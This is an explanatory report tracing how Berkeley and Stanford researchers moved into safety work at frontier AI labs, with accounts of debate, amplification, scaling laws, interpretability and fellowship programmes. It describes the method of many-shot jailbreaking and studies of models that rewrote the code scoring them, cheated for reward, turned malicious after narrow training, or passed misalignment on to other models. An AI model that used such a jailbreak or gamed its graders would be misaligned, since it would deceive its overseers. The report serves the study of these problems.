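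Bowman began a research leave in summer 2022 and spent most of it leading a group at Anthropic on language model alignment and evaluation, according to NYU. One of the group's first papers tested whether people can supervise a model with more knowledge than they have. Volunteers answered hard exam questions with help from a chatbot that was often wrong. They did better than the chatbot alone and better than they did without it. The result was encouraging, but the experiment didn't test a deceptive chatbot.

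In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models for tendencies such as flattering users and helping with misuse, and Bowman was first author of Anthropic's report. His subject had changed a great deal since his doctorate, but he still had to decide what a test score proves. His group now also studies AI welfare, the question of whether models have interests of their own, according to MATS's *Sam Bowman*.

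Potts's students also worked on interpretability. Atticus Geiger, who graduated in 2023, helped develop a way to test explanations of a network by copying internal values from its run on one input into its run on another. If the explanation is right, the output should change as predicted. Geiger went to an alignment and interpretability research group outside the three labs.

Percy Liang's approach to evaluation was broader than Bowman's. Liang, who earned his PhD at Berkeley, directs Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and focuses on making language models open and on "rigorous benchmarking", according to Stanford HAI's *Percy Liang*. In 2022 his centre released Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), which compared 30 models. Developers had mostly chosen their own tests, and models had been tested on an average of only about 18% of HELM's 16 core scenarios, which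 Liang's team raised to 96%.

HELM measured accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One can sort answers into groups by confidence and calculate

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

Say a model answers half its questions with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and answers the other half with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. Its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.1. A second model with the same 65% overall accuracy but no calibration error would be safer to rely on, because users would know when to check its answers.

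Working on HELM was good preparation for testing models before release, and the centre added a safety version in 2024. But few of Liang's students have confirmed safety roles at the labs. Jacob Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley. Sang Michael Xie, whose doctorate was on training data and how models adapt to new tasks, is at OpenAI. He describes his work there as synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which is general model training. The Stanford NLP Group also lists Ananya Kumar at OpenAI and Rohan Taori at Anthropic, but doesn't name their teams.

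Three postdocs from the same list also went to the labs. Esin Durmus joined Anthropic's social impacts team, and Shibani Santurkar and Dimitris Tsipras joined OpenAI. Santurkar and Tsipras had earned their doctorates at MIT under Aleksander Madry, who later led OpenAI's Preparedness team.

One of Tengyu Ma's students may have gone on to alignment work at OpenAI. The name Yining Chen appears on both a 2020 paper with Ma about models that learn from their own labels and OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper, which deals with a similar problem. It may well be the same person, but a shared name isn't enough to count this as a placement.

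### Goodman's students at Anthropic

Mu finished his PhD under Goodman in 2023. On his homepage, he describes his interest as using language in machine learning, for example by training a model on explanations as well as answers. He joined Anthropic's alignment team and, with Durmus and others, co-wrote a 2024 paper on many-shot jailbreaking. In this attack, an attacker fills a long prompt with invented conversations in which an assistant helps with harmful requests, then adds a real request at the end. The attack usually failed with only a handful of conversations, but its success rate rose steadily as the researchers added more, up to 256. It became possible because labs had built models that could read much longer prompts.

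Alex Tamkin, also Goodman's student, studied how to understand and control large language models, and his work at Anthropic was mostly about what people do with them. The difficulty was privacy, since employees shouldn't be reading millions of conversations. Tamkin and his colleagues built a system called Clio (2024) in which Claude does the reading. It works in four steps:

1. Claude summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details.
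2. A program groups similar summaries together.
3. Claude writes a title and description for each group, and the system discards groups with too few users.
4. Claude arranges the groups into broader categories, which analysts can browse.

Clio's main advantage over a benchmark is that nobody needs to know in advance what to look for. It found a network of accounts using Claude to produce search engine spam, although no single conversation looked suspicious. Its weakness is that analysts depend on a model's summaries and can't check most of them against the originals.

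The same method supports the Anthropic Economic Index, which Anthropic launched in 2025 to follow AI's effects on work. The first report matched conversations to a US government list of job tasks. People used Claude to augment their own work, for instance by learning or getting feedback, in 57% of conversations, and automated the task by handing it over in 43%. Anthropic later reported more than 3,000 tasks, with the ten most common making up 24% of the sample. At that point, people on Claude.ai used it to augment their work just over half the time, while businesses that connected to the model through their own software mostly used it to automate tasks. These figures describe Claude's users, who do a lot of programming, rather than the workforce as a whole.

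Tamkin is a borderline case because tracking jobs isn't among the subjects that define a safety role. His biography at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab gives his subject as the societal impacts of AI, but it also includes interpretability. He and Bowman were co-authors of a 2024 study in which models that had learned to game easy tasks occasionally went on to rewrite the code that scored them. The Stanford NLP Group still lists him at Anthropic, but CoCoLab's more recent list has him as an assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego. Goodman took a post as a research engineer at Google DeepMind in addition to his professorship, according to SCAI's *Noah Goodman* (2025).

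### Irving's route from film effects to debate

Geoffrey Irving's doctorate was in physical simulation, not AI. *Methods for the Physically Based Simulation of Solids and Fluids* (Irving, 2007) covers computer simulation of cloth, flesh and water. Ron Fedkiw was his principal adviser. Such simulations divide an object into small pieces, and a violent movement can turn a piece inside out and make the calculation fail. The abstract describes a correction that keeps the simulation stable when this happens.

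Geoffrey Irving worked at Pixar and Weta Digital and has screen credits on *Ratatouille* and *WALL·E*, according to LawZero's page *Geoffrey Irving*. He then co-led a project at Google Brain on proving theorems with neural networks. He took his first safety role about ten years after his PhD, at OpenAI, where he led the Reflection Team. Stanford's *People*, an alumni list for its graphics researchers, still shows him at Otherlab, an engineering company he left long ago.

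Irving's best-known idea is debate, which he published with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. If one says that a million-line program is secure and the other points to a flaw in a single line, the judge needs to check only that line. Irving and his co-authors hoped that lying would usually be harder than exposing a lie.

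They supported this with an analogy from the theory of computation. A judge who can only check a finished solution, such as by confirming that a completed timetable has no clashes, can handle problems in the class NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that theorists believe is much larger and that includes finding the winner in many board games. In a small experiment, the judge was a program that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified 59% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random and 89% when two debaters took turns choosing them.

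In 2026, Irving told 80,000 Hours about experiments in which Beth Barnes, whom he had hired at OpenAI, had people debate physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answer. Barnes fixed several ways of cheating but got stuck on one, in which a dishonest debater gives a long, complicated argument with a mistake that neither side can find. If such an argument has 100 steps and one is wrong, an opponent who challenges a step at random will be wrong 99 times out of 100. Irving and two colleagues published a version of debate in 2025 that avoids the problem under certain assumptions, but he says there is still no good solution.

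At DeepMind, Irving led the Scalable Alignment Team and worked on Sparrow, a 2022 chatbot trained with RLHF to follow a set of rules. Sparrow was fairly good at avoiding racism when it answered factual questions, but he said it readily wrote racist poems after the team trained it on poetry. Irving takes this as a warning that good behaviour may not carry over to new situations. He recalled disagreeing about this at OpenAI with Amodei, who expected good behaviour to generalise as models grew. One old model is weak evidence about current ones, and Irving accepts that better models may generalise better, but he thinks the labs rely too much on this happening.

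He later became chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute. In 2026 he was cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, a research organisation that works on aligning superintelligent systems.

| Stanford PhD | Advisors | Doctoral research | First safety role at a lab | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Bowman | Potts, Manning | Neural network models of text | Anthropic, alignment and evaluation | Anthropic |
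| Long Ouyang | Goodman | Psychology | OpenAI, alignment | Not confirmed |
| Jesse Mu | Goodman | Language in machine learning | Anthropic, alignment | Anthropic |
| Alex Tamkin | Goodman | Understanding and controlling language models | Anthropic, societal impacts (borderline) | UC San Diego |
| Geoffrey Irving | Fedkiw | Simulation of solids and fluids | OpenAI, Reflection Team | Resolution |
| Eric Mitchell | Finn, Manning | Editing and training language models | None confirmed | OpenAI |
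| Archit Sharma | Finn | Robots that learn with little human help | None confirmed | Google DeepMind |
| Rafael Rafailov | Finn | Reinforcement learning from recorded data | None confirmed | Thinking Machines |
| Sang Michael Xie | Liang, Ma | Training data for language models | None; general model training | OpenAI |

### Stanford Statistics

There is no documented case of someone with a Stanford Statistics doctorate in a safety role at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The Stanford NLP Group lists only one statistician among its former PhD students, Kelvin Guu, and describes him as a research scientist at Google AI without mentioning a safety subject. The list covers language researchers, so it would omit statisticians who worked on other subjects, and some of them may have joined safety teams without publishing a biography. Computer scientists still brought statistical methods to the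 labs. HELM's calibration measure and the model of human choice behind DPO are both standard statistical tools, and most of the people who brought them to language models had trained in other departments.

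## Who came from physics, neuroscience and theory rather than AI groups?

Paul Christiano shaped early alignment research more than almost any other Berkeley student, but his doctorate was in theoretical computer science. His advisor, Umesh Vazirani, works mainly on algorithms and quantum computing. Brockman's welcome post mentioned Christiano's awards at STOC, a leading theory conference, and his publications include a paper on getting certifiably random numbers from a quantum device. He also had some contact with Berkeley's AI labs, and shared first authorship of a paper with Chelsea Finn, from the robot-learning group.

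Several other early safety researchers passed through Berkeley or Stanford without belonging to an AI lab there. Most of them were physicists or neuroscientists.

### Feedback from people who lie

In his dissertation, *Manipulation-resistant online learning*, Christiano (2017) asked how well honest users of a recommendation system can do when other users lie. For example, a restaurant might pay some of a website's users to give false ratings.

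In the standard model of online learning, an algorithm makes a series of decisions, learns how bad each one was (its loss), and tries to do almost as well overall as the best fixed strategy in hindsight. In Christiano's version, each decision is for a particular user, who reports the loss and may lie about it. The algorithm doesn't know which users belong to the honest group H, but it should still guarantee that

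total loss of users in H ≤ (total loss of users in H under the best fixed strategy) + a small extra.

The guarantee limits how much damage each liar can do. The limit can be much tighter if the users form a social network in which liars have few links to honest people.

Dishonest raters could distort RLHF in the same way. Christiano's two best-known proposals at OpenAI addressed RLHF's harder problem, which is that even honest raters may be unable to judge an answer.

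### Building up a teacher

A city official probably can't tell whether a design for a whole transit system is good. The official could still split the question up, asking how many people would use each line and what each tunnel would cost. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this into a training method, iterated amplification:

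1. A person H takes a question and splits it into smaller ones. Copies of a model X answer these, and H combines their answers. The person and the copies together are Amplify^H(X).
2. X learns to predict the combined answer directly, without the splitting.
3. H starts again with the improved X.

At first X answers at random, so it can learn only from questions H can answer unaided. Once X has learned those answers, H can use them to answer slightly harder questions, and so on. If every question splits in two and the process goes ten levels deep, X approximates the work of about a thousand copies of H. A second model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines the answers, which saves a lot of human time.

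The team tried the method on five toy tasks. In one, a rule σ sends each number from 1 to 64 to another number, and X has to find where a number ends up after up to 64 applications of σ. To find where 5 ends up after 64 applications, one can ask where it ends up after 32. If the answer is 17, one then asks where 17 ends up after another 32. After six rounds of halving, only single applications remain, which X can look up.

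X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, while the other model needed tens of millions of answers. But a short program played the part of H, so the experiment didn't show that people can split up real problems. Errors could also accumulate. If an answer depends on 64 smaller ones, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, they have only about a 53% chance of all being right.

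### Two experts or one?

In amplification, separate copies of the model answer the smaller questions, while in debate two opponents compete to answer them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the rules. The debaters choose their own answers, which may be the same, so neither is forced to lie. They take turns making short statements, and the one who said the most useful true thing wins.

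The paper's example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They follow one line of argument until one of them has no answer, rather than listing everything that matters about the two places. A debater who changes the subject loses. If Alice had switched to Hawaii, she would have conceded that Bali was better than Alaska.

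This can make a debate much shorter than a full proof. Suppose Alice gives the wrong total for the number of primes up to 2²⁰ (1,048,576). Bob asks for separate totals for the lower and upper halves of the range. If they add up to her original total, at least one of them must also be wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong total, and they repeat the process. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check the addition and whether that number is prime.

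But Alice has to know the right total before she can defend it, and for larger ranges this could take an impossible amount of computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) therefore designed new versions of the game in which an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of work, even if the dishonest one does exponentially more.

The usual comparison is with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. If the expert is equally persuasive whether right or wrong, the judge learns nothing from being persuaded. The judge would have to find the flaw alone, which someone with less knowledge is bad at. A second expert who wins by finding the flaw is able and motivated to point it out.

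Early experiments supported this. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews them and reports that judges did worse with a consultant than with a debate when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. It also reports that human judges often erred because the consultant obscured the evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a related finding that stronger consultants made judges less accurate because the judges agreed with them more often.

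Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human judges on little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general subject. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. After a debate, the share of judges who chose the correct statement from a pair rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

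The gain is real but unimpressive, since random guessing would get 50%. The debate group also started lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Weighted voting among several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. This fits a suggestion in the 2018 paper that juries might help if individual judges believe what they want to hear.

Debate had mixed results with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could have been chance. How well AI judges perform matters because labs can't afford a human judge for every training example.

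Forcing a consultant to argue for wrong answers also makes debate look better than it might be in practice. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let a model defend its own answer to programming and logic problems, with or without a critic that could agree or disagree. The critic helped the judge in three of five model pairings. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims without checking them.

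Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's first statement provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. This fits poorly with the original theory, in which extra rounds let a weak judge settle hard questions. However, the experiment didn't train models to debate, so later rounds may still prove useful in training.

Christiano completed a PhD at Berkeley and, according to the OpenAI Foundation, led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and later worked on safety at the US government's AI institute. In September 2026 he joined the board of the foundation, which controls OpenAI. He is still a government adviser, but in that role he takes no part in matters involving OpenAI.

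Christiano's main job is once again leading the Alignment Research Center, according to *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026), which introduces a series of his lectures. In the lectures, he argued that current training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes only teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

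### The physicists at Anthropic

The three founders of Anthropic known to have doctorates all trained in physics. For his doctorate at Princeton, Dario Amodei studied how groups of nerve cells in the retina fire together, and as a postdoc at Stanford he looked for proteins that could help detect cancer. He moved into AI at the Chinese company Baidu, where he worked on speech recognition.

OpenAI introduced Amodei as a lead author of Baidu's Deep Speech 2 and a main co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and didn't mention Stanford. His Stanford postdoc seems to have had little to do with his route into safety. He later helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3, and by 2020 he and Ilya Sutskever were jointly setting the direction of OpenAI's research.

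Sam McCandlish is the only Anthropic founder with a doctorate from either university. He was a theoretical physicist at Stanford and wrote about quantum gravity. Jared Kaplan has a bachelor's degree from Stanford but a doctorate from Harvard. He was later a postdoc at SLAC, the national laboratory that Stanford runs, so he belongs with Amodei in the separate postdoc category.

Tom Henighan, another Stanford physics PhD, was among Anthropic's first staff. Commenters in the forum thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* relayed reports that Henighan and McCandlish had also left. Henighan works on interpretability, which is clearly a safety role. McCandlish's technical work has mostly been on training large models. He was also Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive rather than a research job, in charge of the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

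### What a power law predicts

Physicists often change one quantity over a huge range and look for a simple rule that describes the result. In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan, Amodei and six others at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which did this for AI. They trained models of very different sizes and measured the loss L, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the actual next piece of text, averaged over many pieces. If the model has N parameters and enough data and training time,

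L(N) = (N_c / N)^α, with α ≈ 0.076 and N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³.

This is a power law. Taking logarithms gives log L = α log N_c − α log N, so the results lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and one can extend the line to models nobody has built.

The formula gives a loss of about 2.38 for a model with a billion parameters. With ten billion, the loss is multiplied by 10^(−0.076), or 0.84, and falls to 1.99. This raises the typical probability that the model assigns to the right next piece of text from about 9% to 14%. Every further tenfold increase in parameters cuts the loss by 16%. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2, and a law like this gave OpenAI some idea of how much the model would improve for the money spent.

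The team found similar laws for the amount of data and computation. The network's shape, such as whether it was deep or wide, mattered much less than its size. Henighan then led a paper showing power laws in models of images, video and mathematics.

Some of the 2020 paper's practical advice was wrong. For ten times the computing budget, it recommended a model about 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data. DeepMind researchers reported in 2022 that model size and data should grow about equally, each by a factor of roughly 3.2. Their 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model outperformed an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters because they had trained it on much more text.

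Safety researchers learned early from scaling laws that much stronger models were coming, but the same laws gave companies a good reason to build them. The loss these laws predict is an average over all kinds of text, so a smooth fall doesn't show when a model will become able to write malware, and labs still have to test for that directly. Research on scaling laws is not a safety role under the definition used here, even though several of the people who did it cared a great deal about safety.

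### From the visual cortex to chatbots

Chris Olah, who did more than anyone else to start interpretability research at the frontier labs, left the University of Toronto as an undergraduate and has no university degree. He worked at Google Brain and OpenAI, then co-founded Anthropic. In 2020 he and his OpenAI colleagues showed how an image classifier recognised cars by combining simpler detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies.

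They also found a neuron in the classifier that nobody could interpret, because it responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In 2022 Olah, Henighan, McCandlish and others at Anthropic studied a likely explanation called superposition, in which a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across many neurons. The patterns overlap, but this does little harm if only a few concepts are relevant at once.

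Neuroscientists already had a tool for finding patterns like these. Bruno Olshausen, who now directs the Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience at Berkeley, published a method called sparse coding with David Field in 1996. It describes a small piece of a photograph, x, as a mixture of patterns d₁, d₂ and so on, in amounts a₁, a₂ and so on. The computer looks for the patterns and amounts that minimise

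‖x − Σ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|.

The first term is the error in reconstructing the picture. The second is a penalty for using patterns, and λ sets its strength. Suppose one pattern reproduces x perfectly in an amount of 1, and four other patterns, at right angles to one another, together reproduce it perfectly in amounts of 0.5 each. Both reconstructions have zero error, but the penalty is λ for the first and 2λ for the second, so the method selects the single pattern. In photographs of nature, sparse coding found short edges at various angles, much like those that cells in the visual cortex respond to.

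For a language model, x is the list of the network's internal values as it processes a piece of text. Solving a new optimisation problem for every x would take too long, so researchers train a small network, a sparse autoencoder, to estimate the amounts in a single step:

a = max(0, Wx + b), with x ≈ Σ aᵢdᵢ + c.

Training minimises the same kind of sum as before, the error plus a penalty on the amounts. The researchers then read the texts that activate each pattern most strongly and try to work out what it represents.

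In 2023 Anthropic used this method to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences and legal language. In a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Henighan co-wrote, the company found millions more. When the team amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude mentioned the bridge in almost every conversation.

Two of the people doing similar work at OpenAI came from Berkeley neuroscience. Dan Mossing did his doctorate on the visual cortex of mice in Hillel Adesnik's lab, and TechCrunch described him in 2025 as an OpenAI interpretability researcher. Tom Dupré la Tour earned his doctorate in France and came to Berkeley only as a postdoc, working with Jack Gallant, who predicts people's brain activity from what they see and hear. Before that, Dupré la Tour had used a form of sparse coding on brain recordings in France.

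At OpenAI, he was second author of a 2024 paper that extracted 16 million features from GPT-4. In 2025 he, Mossing, Olivia Watkins and others used sparse autoencoders to study why training GPT-4o on wrong answers in one narrow area, such as car maintenance, could make it malicious in unrelated conversations. They compared the model's features before and after the training and found one usually active in text by morally dubious characters. Turning this feature up made the original model misbehave, and turning it down in the retrained model reduced the misbehaviour. Further training on a few hundred good answers largely undid the damage.

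The behaviour changed when the researchers changed the feature, which is good evidence that the feature had a causal role. Sparse autoencoders have been less successful as general-purpose detectors. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler probe at spotting harmful intent in users' prompts, and the team cut back its work on them. They also lose information. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's internal values with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the computation.

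Jascha Sohl-Dickstein is the closest link between Anthropic and Berkeley's Redwood Center, where Olshausen works. He did a doctorate in biophysics there, was a postdoc at Stanford and spent years at Google Brain before joining Anthropic. He is best known for inventing diffusion models, which he based on an idea from the physics of heat. He probably has a safety role, since he was senior author of a 2026 study of how AI models fail. The study separated consistent errors, which might suggest that a model is pursuing the wrong goal, from errors that vary between attempts. When the models reasoned for longer, a larger share of their errors tended to be inconsistent.

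## How do internships, residencies and fellowships lead to jobs at the labs?

In January 2017 OpenAI had 45 staff, seven of whom had started as interns. Brockman and two colleagues named the seven in a post welcoming new arrivals: Catherine Olsson, Jonathan Ho, Paul Christiano, Peter Chen, Prafulla Dhariwal, Rein Houthooft and Rocky Duan. OpenAI had introduced all of them in posts the year before, so together these posts are the best early record of temporary places at a frontier lab becoming permanent ones.

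Four of the seven were doctoral students at Berkeley or Stanford. Christiano, Chen and Duan were at Berkeley, and Ho was at Stanford but later earned his PhD at Berkeley. Houthooft came from Ghent, Dhariwal was an MIT undergraduate, and Olsson had an MIT degree in computer science and brain science. Brockman had introduced only Christiano as someone who wrote about AI safety. Chen, Duan and Ho went on to work on robotics or image generation, so these internships gave OpenAI's safety team only one researcher from the two universities.

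Olsson's later career is a reason not to judge too early. OpenAI introduced her as the programmer who had made its reinforcement learning toolkit work with other programming languages. In 2022 she was first author of an Anthropic interpretability paper on how language models continue patterns from earlier in a text.

The posts also give a rough rate of conversion to full-time jobs. OpenAI listed seven people joining for the summer of 2016, and a later OpenAI post added five coming for "a more limited period". (Christiano and Dhariwal aren't among these twelve, because OpenAI had introduced them as ordinary team members.) Five of the twelve had full-time jobs by January, including all three Berkeley and Stanford doctoral students and two of the other nine people. If OpenAI had picked five of the twelve at random, the chance of picking all three students would have been about 1 in 22.

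That preference may be weaker than it looks, because some of the others weren't really available. Eric Price already had a professorship at the University of Texas, and Igor Mordatch was due to start one at Carnegie Mellon. Chen and Duan also already knew people at OpenAI from Pieter Abbeel's lab. The record ends too early to include Harri Edwards, an Edinburgh student among the twelve, who was publishing as an OpenAI researcher by 2018.

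Doctoral alumni also joined through ordinary hiring. The January post announced that Bob McGrew had joined to work on robotics. He had been a PhD candidate in Stanford's AI lab, then spent a decade at the software company Palantir.

### Summers and residencies

Internships suit doctoral students because they fit into a summer and usually produce a paper. The student can use more computing power than most universities provide, and the lab sees how the student works before offering a job. Joshua Achiam, for instance, went from summer intern to full-time safety researcher at OpenAI within the year.

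Google DeepMind takes on student researchers, who must be enrolled in a degree programme and work with a researcher at the company. This favours universities with many AI students, but not Berkeley or Stanford in particular.

Residencies were for people who wanted to change fields. Google Brain started a one-year residency in 2016 that was meant to resemble graduate school in deep learning. Applicants didn't need a PhD. In 2021, OpenAI announced a six-month residency at full salary for researchers and engineers from other fields. Neither programme was specifically about safety, so even a good conversion rate would be little evidence about safety teams.

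CHAI's interns work at a university rather than a company. A doctoral student or postdoc usually supervises the project, as Erik Jenner and Scott Emmons did before they joined Google DeepMind. Interns can therefore get to know people who later work at the labs, but the internship itself leads more directly to a paper or a PhD application than to a job.

### Paying students to stay where they are

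OpenAI's Superalignment team tried to get graduate students working on its problems without hiring them. In December 2023, OpenAI announced the $10 million *Superalignment Fast Grants* in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Academic labs, non-profits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research. They didn't need experience in alignment.

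OpenAI told applicants that it hoped to pay the computing money directly to students, not through their universities, so that they could decide how to use it. A student's computing budget normally comes from the advisor's grants, which gives the advisor a lot of influence over what the student studies. With $75,000 of their own, students in a theory or statistics group could run alignment experiments unrelated to those grants.

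OpenAI hoped to extend the fellowship beyond the first year, but it dissolved the team about five months after announcing the money. At Berkeley, the programme supported Wu's theoretical work on weak-to-strong generalisation. Wu's grant doesn't count as a placement, because paying for a student's safety research is not the same as recruiting the student.

### Fellowships that don't require a degree

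The Anthropic Fellows Program is the largest lab programme now running. It began in March 2025 as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, aimed at mid-career professionals who wanted to move into safety research. It grew out of about a dozen projects that Anthropic's researchers had done with outsiders over the previous year. By autumn 2026 the program had taken more than 200 fellows, according to Anthropic, and had shortened the fellowship from six months to four.

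Each Anthropic fellow picks a project proposed by one of the company's researchers and develops it with that researcher. Fellows aren't employees, and they mostly work with openly available models and public interfaces. Anthropic expects them to produce something public, such as a paper. The company says it cares more about applicants' ability to do research than about their credentials, and that successful fellows have come from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity.

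One project found an effect called subliminal learning. The fellows made a "teacher" model prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. When they trained a "student" model on the numbers, it came to prefer owls too, although the numbers had no apparent connection with owls. Misaligned behaviour could pass from teacher to student in the same way, even after careful filtering of the data. The effect appeared only when both models came from the same base model. The result has practical consequences because labs often train models on text written by other models.

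OpenAI started a similar programme, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, in 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) invited researchers, engineers and practitioners from computer science, social science, cybersecurity and other fields. It promised to put research ability and technical judgement ahead of "specific credentials", but it does require references. Fellows get mentors and credits for OpenAI's models, but no access to its internal systems. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) calls it a six-month programme, although the published dates, 14 September to 5 February, span just under five months.

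The announcement met with some suspicion. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* reports that the journalist Ronan Farrow pointed out that it came close to the publication of an investigation of OpenAI. When the investigation's reporters had asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, a company representative replied that this was "not, like, a thing". An outside fellowship is cheaper than a permanent safety team. Fellows without internal access can't study a model before its release, but they can still do useful work on released models.

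MATS, a non-profit in Berkeley, predates both fellowships, and its fellows go on to work for many employers. It pairs them with mentors from all three labs and from organisations such as Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. MATS says its summer 2026 programme offered fellows twelve weeks with a mentor and a research manager. It has since moved to three rounds a year, starting with that autumn's round.

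| Programme | Open to | Length | Money | Published outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fellowship, 2023 | Graduate students | 1 year | $75,000 stipend; $75,000 for computing and research | None | OpenAI |
| Anthropic Fellows, 2026 | Anyone who can do the research | 4 months | $3,850 a week; about $15,000 a month for computing | Over 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic | Anthropic; Anthropic |
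| OpenAI Safety Fellowship, 2026–27 | Outside researchers, engineers and practitioners | Just under 5 months | Monthly stipend and model credits | First round ends in February 2027 | OpenAI |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | Researchers in alignment, security, governance and other tracks | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month; $8,000 a month for computing; housing, meals and travel | About 80% of pre-2025 alumni work in AI safety or security | MATS; MATS |

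Anthropic's weekly rate applies to the rounds that started in May and July 2026. Over four months it comes to about $66,000, more than most American doctoral students receive in a year.

### How much to trust the success rates

Anthropic's 35% is the only figure in the table for people moving from a safety programme into safety jobs at the same lab. If it applied to 200 fellows, it would mean at least 70 hires. The true number may be lower, because the 200 may include people who haven't finished, but the programme is still a major source of Anthropic's safety staff.

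It is harder to know how many of these fellows Anthropic would have hired anyway. Suppose 35 of every 100 fellows get jobs there, and 20 of those would have been hired through a normal application. The fellowship then accounts for 15 hires and served only as a long assessment for the other 20. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would help to estimate how many hires the fellowship accounts for, but Anthropic's figures don't include that comparison.

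The figures for papers are also hard to compare. In its call for the May and July rounds, Anthropic wrote that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers. It later reported that over 65% had published work. The programme may have become less productive as it grew, or more recent fellows may have had less time to publish.

MATS's 80% figure counts alumni at non-profits, government institutes and start-ups as well as the labs, so it is not a conversion rate for the labs. It includes organizations such as Apollo Research, which MATS alumni co-founded. In a mailing-list announcement, MATS applied the figure to alumni who finished before 2025, but in its forum post for the same round it wrote only that about 80% of alumni work in the field. The mailing-list version is better because recent fellows may still be studying or looking for work.

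More detailed evidence comes from a survey that MATS sent to alumni in the third quarter of 2025, which got 123 replies. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of the results, warns that answering was voluntary and that successful alumni were much more likely to answer. MATS reported 446 fellows in total at around that time, so well over half probably didn't reply. The survey also asked alumni how much MATS had helped them, which they can't really know because they don't know what they would have done without it.

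A job at a frontier lab after a safety fellowship isn't necessarily a safety role, and some fellows end up making models more capable. An earlier MATS survey of alumni who had finished before the winter of 2023–24 quotes three of them in a passage about capabilities work. Two were at Anthropic, where one was on the pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of a model's training, and the other divided their time between alignment and pretraining. These three people are a small share of the alumni.

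The programmes' success rates can't be added together. Someone can go through MATS, then the Anthropic programme, then take a job at Anthropic, and both programmes will count the job as a success.

### Who has a head start

The fellowships have made it easier to enter safety research without a PhD, but they have also brought much of the field to Berkeley. MATS prefers fellows to work there in person, though some groups are in London and exceptional candidates can work remotely. Anthropic offers its fellows a workspace in Berkeley or London. OpenAI's fellows can use desks at Constellation, a Berkeley centre for AI safety researchers.

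Berkeley doctoral students can take part in MATS without moving, and Stanford is about an hour away by car. MATS reduces this advantage by paying for travel and housing. This does little for people who can't leave home for ten weeks, and it probably doesn't make up for the chances local students have to meet researchers during the rest of the year.

Personal connections could matter more than distance. Sam Bowman, who has a linguistics PhD from Stanford, is among the possible mentors for Anthropic's fellows, and Micah Carroll, on leave from Berkeley, mentors for MATS. Mentors know which university groups do good work in their area, and they may give more weight to a reference from an old advisor. Such preferences had more room before the summer 2026 round, when MATS first reviewed applications centrally instead of having each mentor's group review its own. Comparing fellows' universities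 before and after that change would be a decent test of whether connections had mattered.

Doctoral students near the labs can also work with them outside these programmes. Ruiqi Zhong worked part-time at Anthropic during his Berkeley PhD, which is much easier to arrange when the office is across the bay. In the more formal BAIR Open Research Commons, researchers from member companies work with Berkeley AI Research students on projects they publish openly. Students can meet possible employers this way, but the Commons covers AI research in general, not just safety.

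### Professors on leave

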